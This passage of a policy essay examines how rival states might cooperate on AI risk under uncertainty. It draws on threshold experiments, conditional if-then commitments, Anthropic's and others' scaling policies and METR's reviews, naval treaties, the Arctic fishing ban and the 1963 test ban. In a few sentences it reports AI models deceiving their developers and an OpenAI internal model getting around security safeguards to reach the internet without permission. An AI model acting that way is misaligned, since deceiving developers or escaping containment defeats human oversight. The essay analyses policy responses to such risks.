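The veil of uncertainty removes disputes over who gains. Barrett and Dannenberg's ten players had no such dispute, because they all had the same money and prices and faced the same possible loss. A veil could not have made them more equal, yet cooperation still collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, because contributing no longer made enough difference to each player's own outcome. Na and Shin's model has no threshold, so this problem does not arise in it.

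The two approaches give consistent results when the total stakes are uncertain. Finus and Pintassilgo find that when all countries share the same uncertainty about the size of the benefits, the treaty has three members whether or not the countries learn the size first. This fits the 2012 experiment, in which uncertainty about the size of the damage made no difference. A player who considers only the average loss has as much reason to avoid an uncertain loss averaging €15 as a loss of exactly €15.

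### Which uncertainty AI presents

The United States and China know roughly how much computing power each has, and can guess which of them an AI freeze would favour. They know much less about who will lead in 2040, so a rule meant to last for decades should be easier to agree on than a freeze next year. Na and Shin's case for negotiating early applies here, because the rivals learn more with each year of competition about what they would lose by stopping.

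Loss of control looks more like the threshold games. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people could no longer control it, or whether such a point exists. Experts also disagree about the odds, which resembles the version of the game in which players did particularly badly. A developer that trains a slightly more capable system adds a little to a shared risk and keeps much of the profit, like a player who withholds a chip. The AI problem is harder, though, because a single developer might cross the threshold alone, however careful the others are, whereas in the games a generous player's chips can make up for those a mean player withholds.

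A larger possible loss makes cooperation easier. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the uncertainty that players can tolerate grows in proportion to what they stand to lose. If the loss had been €1,500 instead of €15, an extra chip would have returned €15.05 even in the widest range, and each player would have gained by cooperating. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion from a treaty model in which the countries' own pollution affects the risk of a sudden jump in damage. If the jump is large enough, the model can sustain much larger treaties than usual.

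A government that fears extinction might therefore accept costly limits without knowing where the threshold is, but a sceptical government would not, because it weights the loss by the small chance that a threshold exists. If a player in the original game had thought that chance was one in a hundred, the last chip needed to reach 150 would have been worth only €0.20 to them. Everyone in the experiments received the same information about the danger, so the experiments did not test a group whose members disagree about whether it exists, as is the case with AI.

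### What the games leave out

Unlike a government, a student deciding whether to spend a few euros has no voters, army or intelligence service. The online study shows that the effect is not confined to students, at least when the target is demanding, but no experiment can show that a cabinet would behave like ten anonymous strangers. Hurlstone and colleagues also acknowledge that matching the sums and ranges in such games to the real ones is extremely difficult. The dividing line of 15.8 chips does not indicate how precisely scientists would have to locate a dangerous level of AI capability.

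More importantly, the players could only make promises, whereas states can also inspect each other, pay each other and punish those that cheat or stay out. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that when countries know where a threshold is, fear of crossing it can be enough to make them cooperate. When they don't know, the treaty itself has to enforce cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg give the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as an example. Governments signed that treaty before anyone knew how much chlorine would make Antarctic ozone collapse, and the restrictions gave countries a reason to join regardless of where the danger point was.

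Governments can also choose a limit, as they did in 2009 when they agreed to keep global warming below 2°C. Within a year they were discussing 1.5°C. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that deeply uncertain tipping points are poor policy goals, and that discussing them leads people to mistake chosen limits like these for properties of the climate. A cap on the computing power used to train an AI model would also be a chosen limit. Slightly exceeding it would not automatically cause a disaster, so the cap would deter nobody unless the treaty attached a penalty.

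## Commitments that take effect when evidence appears

Two governments that disagree about whether AI will become dangerous may still agree on what evidence would change their minds. If they do, they can make a commitment now that takes effect when that evidence appears, and postpone the argument about the danger until more is known. Governments have made conditional commitments like this about battleships, greenhouse gases and fishing. AI companies have made them since 2023, and some have already had to decide what to do when a model came close to a threshold.

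### The parts of a conditional commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea for AI, set it out in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development until it does. A commitment of this kind has five parts, which Karnofsky's main example illustrates:

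1. The trigger. In the example, it is a model that could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction, with perhaps a 10% chance of success. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
2. The judge, who decides whether the trigger has occurred. A true test would have volunteers build real weapons, so testers use substitutes such as laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or written questions. Developers did most of this testing themselves in 2024, and Karnofsky wanted outside auditors to check it.
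3. The response. The developer may release the model only in a form from which determined users would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot manage both, it should not keep the model at all.
4. The deadline. Safeguards can take longer to build than models, so Karnofsky suggested responding when tests show that the capability is near.
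5. The penalty for breaking the promise. A voluntary policy has none beyond embarrassment, and Karnofsky expected that governments would eventually have to enforce these commitments by law.

Karnofsky thought both sides of the AI debate could accept such a promise. People who expect the capability soon would expect safeguards soon, and people who think it will never arrive would think they were agreeing to little more than tests.

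### What a warning is worth

The signing inequality shows why a sceptic might agree. Take again the state that puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, and a measure that costs 2 and would remove a tenth of a possible loss of 1000. Suppose that a certain warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing if AI is dangerous and a 1% chance if it is safe. After seeing the sign, the state should revise its estimate to

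p = (0.001 × 0.5) / (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 4.8%

The measure now has an expected gain of 0.048 × 0.1 × 1000 = 4.8, up from 0.1, so the state takes it.

The sceptical state also loses little by promising this in advance. It thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the sign will ever appear, so the promise has an expected loss of 0.02 and an expected gain of 0.05. The worried state, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, would prefer to act at once, for a net gain of 8. A conditional agreement is worth only about 4.9 to it, mainly because half of the dangerous worlds give no warning, but that is still much better than no agreement.

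These results depend heavily on the quality of the warning sign.

| Warning sign | Sceptic's estimate afterwards | Expected gain from a measure costing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.8% | 4.8 |
| Vaguer, so that it appears in 5% of safe worlds | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| Disputed, because the sceptic thinks it equally likely in safe and dangerous worlds | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| Late, so that the measure removes only 3% of the risk | 4.8% | 1.4 |

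In the last three cases, the sceptical state would regret its promise when the sign appeared. Even in the first case, it would put the chance of a false alarm at 95%. A government that must impose costs on its own companies over a danger it still considers unlikely will be tempted to decide that the sign has not really appeared.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Zhipu AI from China, accepted the commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more had joined by the following February. Each company promised to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not make the risk acceptable. But each company sets its own threshold, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate",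 and judges its own models.

The next day, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, ministers from 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without safeguards. China attended the summit but did not sign the statement. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without shared thresholds.

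The companies' promises have had more effect than the ministers' pledge. In a review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 it also applied stricter safeguards to its most capable models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, so the voluntary promises led to laws, though not to an international agreement. These laws mostly require companies to have thresholds and disclose them, but let each company choose what they are.

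### How the thresholds worked in practice

Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023 and has the longest public record. The first version "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind capabilities, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. It said that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone.

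Biological weapons were a particularly difficult case. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, especially since more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company introduced the safeguards anyway as a precaution. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened its case. This is a problem for a treaty based on similar triggers, because its members would have to convince each other.

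Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The person who led the rewrite acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had let people believe the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast", although the company had always kept the right to revise it. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

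Companies can also change their thresholds without abandoning them. Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026. A revision in April 2026 usefully clarified that a threshold about AI doubling "the rate of progress" referred to AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic widened the group of insiders that its security standard did not have to protect against, in the same month that the stricter safeguards first took effect. A company might make such a change because it had learned from experience or because its promises had become inconvenient, and a foreign government could not easily tell which.

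Other companies revised their policies too. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and in September Google DeepMind added a threshold for a similar risk, models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes to deal with moving thresholds by acting on the commitments people would have written in 2020. They might have promised to pause if an AI seemed to deceive its developers, which has since happened. But people in 2020 had little idea what such behaviour would look like, and a sceptic could fairly say that deception in a laboratory test is weaker evidence of danger than it would have seemed then. The proposal is better as a check on later revisions to thresholds than as a rule for when to pause.

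A dispute in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether even a numerical trigger has been met. Anthropic's threshold for AI research and development is crossed if AI makes capabilities improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. In August the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, as Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. METR, which had access to the private version of the company's report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who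 works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded from METR's published evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

On 2 November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a document dated 9 November, it wrote that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on the progress it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, because the policy lets the company count expected as well as observed progress.

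Counting expected progress makes sense when evidence arrives late. Anthropic had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and later added that this had already happened. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it. A government asked to restrain its own companies because a rival's threshold had been met would see far less than METR did.

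Under the 2026 policy, crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to plans for closer monitoring, security research and further reports, but does not require it to stop. On 30 November it nevertheless delayed training its next model until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Experts can probably agree more easily on whether such an incident has occurred than on whether research has become twice as fast. But someone still has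 to decide how serious an incident must be to count, and the United States and China have not settled this for their own incident alerts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also a conditional commitment, though a change in the company's own opinion would trigger it.

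### Promises that depend on a rival

Some triggers concern what another country does. They do not require scientists to agree on anything, and governments have more experience with them.

In January 1936, with earlier naval treaties about to expire, Japan left the negotiations in London. It wanted parity with Britain and the United States, and the naval powers disputed whether it would accept limits on its ships. In March those two countries and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty without Japan. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and guns to a calibre of 14 inches, but two clauses would loosen the limits if other countries did not cooperate.

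Article 4 of the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936 limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any country that had signed the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty failed to accept 14 inches by 1 April 1937. Everyone could see whether this condition had been met, and the treaty specified exactly what would follow. Japan refused, the limit rose, and the United States put 16-inch guns on its next battleships. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns because it was unwilling to delay its own ships, so they carried smaller guns than the new limit allowed.

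Article 25 was harder to apply. A party could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them and the party thought its security required a response. It had to notify and consult the other parties first. Japan was building in secret, so in February 1938 the three governments asked it to confirm that it was observing the 35,000-ton limit. Japan declined, and they treated this as sufficient evidence. In June they raised their limit to 45,000 tons. Their suspicion was correct, but they did not know the size of the ship Japan had begun in November 1937, the Yamato, which was about 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns.

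For about two years the treaty influenced what its members built, and in 1937 Britain persuaded Germany and the Soviet Union to accept similar limits. Germany was already secretly exceeding them with the Bismarck. The system ended when war broke out in 1939. The two clauses had made it safer to sign, since no party had to fear being stuck with inferior ships, but they also allowed one country outside the treaty to raise the limits for every member.

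AI developers have reserved a similar freedom. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could include an "escape clause" for when a company that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The London gun clause was better designed than a general right to adjust, because it specified the exact new limit in advance. An AI agreement could likewise specify which safeguards a country may relax if a rival stays out, and which it must keep.

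The EU tried the opposite approach, promising to do more if others joined. In March 2007 its leaders committed to cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020. They offered to cut them by 30% if other developed countries made "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. By then the dispute was more about who should pay than about the science.

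The EU never activated the offer. Its leaders had given no formula for what counted as comparable, and they would decide for themselves whether others had done enough. The EU considered the voluntary pledges from the 2009 Copenhagen summit insufficient and repeated its offer afterwards. In 2010 the European Commission calculated that the recession had lowered the yearly cost of the 20% target from €70 billion to €48 billion, and that a 30% cut would cost €81 billion. Some governments wanted to move to 30% anyway, but others, including Poland, objected.

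The offer was probably also too small to influence anyone. The extra ten percentage points amounted to roughly 1% of world emissions, which gave the United States and China little reason to change their energy policies. In 2020, when the pandemic depressed emissions, the EU's emissions were about 31% below 1990 levels, so it met the higher target without having adopted it. For 2030, it set a target of cutting emissions by at least 40% regardless of what other countries did.

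An offer to slow AI development if rivals also slow down could fail in the same way if nobody defines what counts as a matching slowdown. But it would have more leverage, because the United States and China dominate AI computing and each would gain a good deal if the other slowed down.

### Evidence of danger or evidence of safety

AI companies' thresholds mostly allow development until someone finds evidence of danger. The agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean instead forbids commercial fishing until there is enough evidence to manage it safely.

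The high seas around the North Pole cover 2.8 million square kilometres. As the ice retreated, governments did not know whether fish would move there in commercial quantities, or how soon. In 2015 the five countries with Arctic coasts declared that they would keep their fishing fleets out for the time being. In 2018 they signed a binding treaty with China, Japan, South Korea, Iceland and the EU, which took effect in June 2021. The parties may authorise commercial fishing only under the rules of a regional fisheries organisation or interim rules they adopt together. They run a joint research programme, meet at least every two years to consider the results, and decide important questions by consensus. The ban lasts for 16 years and then renews for five years at a time unless a party objects.

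This rule gives countries a stronger incentive to do research. If they learn nothing, the ocean stays closed, so those that hope to fish there have a reason to pay for the science. Under a rule that requires evidence of danger before restricting an activity, those that profit from the activity gain if nobody investigates.

The signatories had learned from the Bering Sea, where foreign fleets caught more than a million tonnes of pollock a year in international waters in the late 1980s. By 1992 almost no pollock were left to catch there. The countries involved suspended fishing in 1993 and agreed the next year not to resume until the stock reached 1.67 million tonnes. They also agreed in advance whose estimate of the stock would count. The trigger is unusually clear, but the countries adopted it only after the stock had collapsed, and the fishery is still closed more than 30 years later.

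The Arctic agreement is weak evidence that rivals will accept costly restraint, though, because nobody was fishing there commercially. In the inequality, c was close to zero, so even a state that doubted the risk to fish stocks had little reason to refuse. The lack of fishing also makes it hard to show that the treaty has changed any fleet's behaviour so far. Still, it grew from a declaration by five countries into a treaty with ten parties in three years, which is fast by diplomatic standards.

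*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that has elements of both approaches. It would apply to civilian and military models whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. Public AI safety institutes would set and revise this threshold, which in earlier proposals reviewed by the paper ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). The institutes would test each model at regular intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused. Inspections and the tracking of AI chips would help to reveal secret projects. The treaty would need both the United States and China as members. It includes no penalty for a government that lets training continue.

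Their draft provisions don't make clear what happens when test results are ambiguous. Under one sentence, the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Under the next, governments must pause development if the institutes determine that it does. Anthropic's biology results would have met neither condition, because the company could not show whether the risk was low or high. The model would have had to wait under the first sentence, but its developer could have continued under the second.

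Researchers disagree about which standard to use. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Luca Righetti expects that policymakers will need proof of danger before they intervene. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would be hard to dispute, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps novices make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to show that a system is safe, as other high-risk industries do, although they accept that developers cannot yet fully explain how their systems work. The UK's AI safety institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Strictly requiring proof of safety before training might therefore stop every model above the threshold.

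The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants to halt AI development without waiting for a trigger. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Some models already public in 2025 exceeded the higher limit, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. The halt would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly for decades.

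MIRI's researchers argue that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and that a halt becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and methods improve. If they are right that the first clear evidence might come too late for any response, a conditional treaty does little good, because the r in the inequality would be almost zero by the time the trigger occurred. But a sceptical state would not sign their draft. Even if a halt removed the whole risk, the state that puts the risk at 0.1% would expect a gain of only 0.001 × 1000 = 1. It would lose far more than that from a halt, and more than the 2 it would lose from the modest measure. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

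States might find it easier to require evidence of safety for things that nobody does yet, as they did in the Arctic. One candidate is giving an AI system independent control of nuclear weapons, which even the six authors with opposed views of AI's future agreed current systems should not have. Another is leaving AI research entirely to AI systems, but this is becoming harder to forbid. Anthropic has told investors that AI is already accelerating its research, and each further step towards full automation gives the leading companies, and the governments that rely on them, more to lose from a ban.

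## The 1963 partial test ban and radioactive fallout

A conditional commitment takes effect only when there is evidence of danger, but governments can also act on a harm that people already suffer, without resolving their larger dispute. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did so on 5 August 1963, when they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They still disagreed about how to end the arms race and how to detect secret tests, but all three had reasons to stop spreading radioactive debris, known as fallout, over the rest of the world.

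### From Castle Bravo to baby teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 8 megatons (equal to 8 million tons of TNT), but it was about 15 megatons, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Fallout drifted east onto inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose crew developed radiation sickness. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimated in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000) that 67 people on Rongelap atoll, three of them unborn, received an average of 1.9 sieverts before their evacuation. The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, and a sudden dose of about one sievert is enough to cause illness.

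These people lived or worked within a few hundred kilometres of the explosion. But hydrogen bombs also threw debris into the stratosphere that fell all over the world, sometimes for years. One component, strontium-90, behaves like calcium in the body and collects in growing bones. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed the country's nuclear weapons, measured it in bones from autopsies, without asking the families, and found the highest concentrations in infants and children. The public knew little of this programme but heard a lot about strontium-90. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate for president in 1956, called it "the most dreadful poison in the world", as Mangano recounts in *Incisors in the heartland* (2011).

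In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring strontium-90 in baby teeth, which children shed naturally. A citizens' committee in St. Louis, working with scientists at Washington University, began collecting them within months and had more than 300,000 by 1970. Children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950.

Eric Reiss, a physician from the university, presented results from the survey to the US Senate in support of the treaty. These cannot have included the famous 50-fold increase, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The survey's laboratory had opened only in 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The thousands of families who had taken part probably contributed as much to the survey's influence in 1963 as its measurements did.

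### The dispute over small doses

Experts agreed that large doses of radiation kill, but they disagreed about whether the tiny doses that fallout gave to everyone were harmful. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, said that radiation from the tests was far below any harmful level, but geneticists objected. In the 1920s Hermann Muller had found that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies in proportion to the dose, and in 1954 his colleague Alfred Sturtevant argued that there was almost certainly no safe threshold for humans either. According to Caron's *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (2003), Sturtevant was not campaigning against the bomb and acknowledged that the gains from testing might be worth the risk.

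The geneticist Edward Lewis extended the argument to cancer in 1957. He compared four groups of people exposed to radiation and found that leukaemia rose in a straight line with the dose. The chemist Linus Pauling used this finding to calculate deaths from fallout. In January 1958 he gave the UN a petition against testing from more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries.

On 20 February 1958 Pauling appeared on San Francisco television to debate Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb. Pauling said that testing at the current rate would cause genetic defects in 15,000 children a year. Teller replied that the alleged damage had "not been proved" by any decent statistics and that small doses might even be helpful. Teller and a colleague had written that worldwide fallout was as dangerous as being one ounce overweight. Willard Libby, a chemist on the AEC, claimed fallout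 could increase 15,000 times without hazard, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*.

Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to. In 1963, the worst year, fallout gave the average person 0.11 thousandths of a sievert by UNSCEAR's later estimate, roughly a twentieth of what people get from natural sources. Radiation-protection bodies now commonly assume a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, in proportion even at small doses. On that assumption, each person's risk from the year's fallout was

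0.00011 × 0.05 = 0.0000055

or about one in 180,000, which most people would ignore. Multiplied by the 3.2 billion people then alive, it comes to about 17,600 deaths. If there is a safe threshold above 0.11 thousandths of a sievert, the number is zero. Doctors could not have settled the question by counting cases, because the extra deaths would have been scattered among many millions of ordinary cancers.

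Teller believed that testing deterred the Soviet Union and protected freedom, which he ranked above peace, so his case did not depend on the medical question about fallout. By the end of the debate, he and Pauling were both arguing mainly from their values, according to *The Pauling-Teller Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology.

UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits UNSCEAR's first report with laying the scientific grounds for the treaty, but the treaty contains no dose limit or estimate of deaths. Its preamble expresses a wish to end "the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances", a goal someone could support whether they believed the contamination had killed 10,000 people or none. Experts agreed on a narrower finding, that radioactive debris from the tests was reaching everyone.

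### Three inspections or seven

Governments had first tried to ban all tests. The Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to President Eisenhower in 1956 that no country could test in secret, so a ban needed no international controls. Eisenhower answered that only the largest explosions were sure to be noticed. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed on the outline of a monitoring system, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing that November while they negotiated. But new American data showed that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought.

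The United States and Britain therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three visits a year on its territory, and the Americans eventually came down to seven. The two sides also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, who would be on the teams, and which tremors would justify a visit. If a year brought 100 unexplained tremors, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 3% chance of reaching the test site with three visits and a 7% chance with seven. Better intelligence would improve both chances, but the dispute over the number of visits seems to have been more about trust than seismology.

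An explosion in the air is much easier to detect than one underground, because the fallout that makes it harmful also crosses borders, and other countries can collect it. Both sides agreed that they could police a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water with equipment they already had, so neither had to admit foreign inspectors. The closest AI equivalent would be a harm that reaches the public, such as a flood of fake images, whereas a training run in a guarded data centre is more like an underground test.

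The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev rejected an Anglo-American offer of a partial ban in 1962 but called for one on 2 July 1963. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and lasted ten days. The treaty allows underground tests unless they send radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

### Why 1963

Fear of fallout explains what the three governments banned better than it explains the timing. People had feared fallout for nine years, and Moscow had rejected much the same treaty a year earlier. American opinion was also divided. The anti-testing group SANE had 150 chapters, but a Gallup poll in July 1961 found that Americans approved of testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Soon afterwards, the Soviet Union ended the three-year pause in testing with a huge series of tests, and the United States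 then resumed its own.

In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes both as eager afterwards to ease tensions and calm public fears. In December Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections, though the two sides kept arguing over how many to allow. The crisis fits the timing of the treaty better than fallout does, but a wish for better relations could have produced many kinds of agreement, such as the June 1963 agreement to set up a direct communications link between Moscow and Washington. Fallout helps to explain why they also banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

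Arms Control Wonk gives a more technical motive, that Khrushchev was ready to sign once Soviet scientists had shown they could improve weapons by testing underground. If so, he was relying on very little experience, because the Soviet Union had carried out only two underground tests by the end of 1962, compared with 89 by the United States, according to the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997).

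Documents published by the National Security Archive show that American officials also hoped a test ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. A partial ban could help only by making a new country's tests harder and more expensive. It did not stop China, which refused to sign and exploded its first bomb in October 1964, or India, which had joined the treaty and tested underground in 1974.

In the earlier inequality, the treaty's b was large because it reduced fallout, calmed voters and improved relations. Weapons designers could continue their work underground, so c was small. Neither government had to change its estimate of how likely the arms race was to end in catastrophe.

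### What changed after the treaty

The Acronym Institute's figures show how far testing moved underground. The atmospheric column includes a few underwater tests and the two bombs dropped on Japan.

| | Atmospheric, to end of 1963 | Atmospheric, 1964–1996 | Underground, to end of 1963 | Underground, 1964–1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union and Britain | 457 | 0 | 136 | 1,199 |
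| France | 4 | 46 | 5 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 23 | 0 | 22 |

The three signatories fully kept their promise. They had already cut back on atmospheric testing before signing, and carried out only four atmospheric explosions in 1963, all American. But after the informal pause that began in 1958, the Soviet Union conducted 136 atmospheric tests in two years, whereas the treaty has held for more than six decades.

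Fallout kept coming down for some time after the tests stopped. In Tokyo, the yearly deposit of caesium-137, another long-lived product of the bombs, peaked at 1,930 becquerels per square metre in 1963. It fell to 597 the next year and 81 in 1967, a drop of 96% in four years, according to data in Aoyama (2018), *Long-range transport of radiocaesium derived from global fallout and the Fukushima accident*. The deposit had also fallen during the earlier pause in testing, from 872 in 1959 to 229 in 1960, before rising again when testing resumed. This makes it hard to attribute the decline after 1963 to anything except the end of large atmospheric tests. By the 1990s, the world's average yearly dose from fallout was below 0.006 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the 1963 peak.

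France and China slowed this improvement by continuing to test in the atmosphere. From 1968 Chinese tests were the main source of new strontium-90 in the northern hemisphere, and until 1976 French tests were the main source in the southern. France tested at two atolls in Polynesia despite its neighbours' protests, and in July 1974 rain brought fallout from one explosion down on Tahiti. Australia and New Zealand had by then taken France to the International Court of Justice, and France moved its tests underground after that year. China's last atmospheric test was in 1980. French and Chinese atmospheric tests after 1963 had a combined yield of about 31 megatons, compared with 170 for the 1962 tests alone. The treaty therefore removed most of the harm even though two of the five nuclear powers did not join it.

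The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. The United States carried out 47 tests in 1963 and 45 in 1964. Underground explosions were usually smaller, and most released little radiation. However, 32 of those in Nevada leaked enough to contaminate land outside the test site.

### Did a partial ban prevent a full one?

Burr and Montford suggest in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the treaty was "a major global public health success". A 2002 US government study estimated 15,000 cancer deaths from fallout in the United States, and more years of testing like 1962 would have added to that number. The treaty also helped prepare for later agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recalls the 1963 signatories' promise to seek an end to all tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation considers the 1963 treaty a precedent for the 1974 limit on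 the size of underground tests and for the comprehensive ban of 1996, which is still not in force.

On a less favourable reading, the treaty made the arms race easier for the public to tolerate. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests "a routine event". Parents who had worried about strontium-90 in milk had no comparable reason to object to underground tests in Nevada. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, also thinks that the treaty did little to limit the arms race, though it made testing more expensive for newcomers.

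An example with invented numbers shows when fixing a visible harm can reduce support for a larger agreement. Suppose a government values an end to fallout at 3 and the further benefit of ending underground tests at 1. It counts giving up atmospheric tests as a loss of 0.5, and giving up underground tests and accepting inspectors as a loss of 3. If a full ban is the only one on offer, the government signs, because the gain of 4 exceeds the loss of 3.5. If a partial ban is also on offer, the government prefers it, for a net gain of 2.5. When someone later proposes to ban underground tests as well, the government refuses, because it would gain 1 and lose 3. But if it counts giving up underground tests and accepting inspectors as a loss of 5, it would have rejected a full ban anyway, so the partial ban did not prevent one.

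The second case seems closer to what happened. The three powers negotiated almost continuously from October 1958 to January 1962 and could not agree on a full ban, even though public alarm about fallout was already widespread. A treaty with only three inspections would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which debated for almost three weeks before approving a treaty that still allowed underground tests. However, the gap between three and seven inspections was small enough that a few more years of alarm might have closed it. It is also hard to tell how much the treaty quietened the protests, since the Vietnam War soon gave activists another cause.

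The negotiators could have done more to advance a ban on all tests. They promised in the preamble to continue negotiating, but set no deadline and gave each of the three original parties a veto over amendments. In January 1991, at the request of more than a third of the members, a conference met to consider extending the treaty to underground tests, but the United States announced that it would block any amendment. By contrast, the ozone negotiators of 1987 scheduled a second cut in CFCs that only a large majority could stop.

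## AI agreements based on harms already happening

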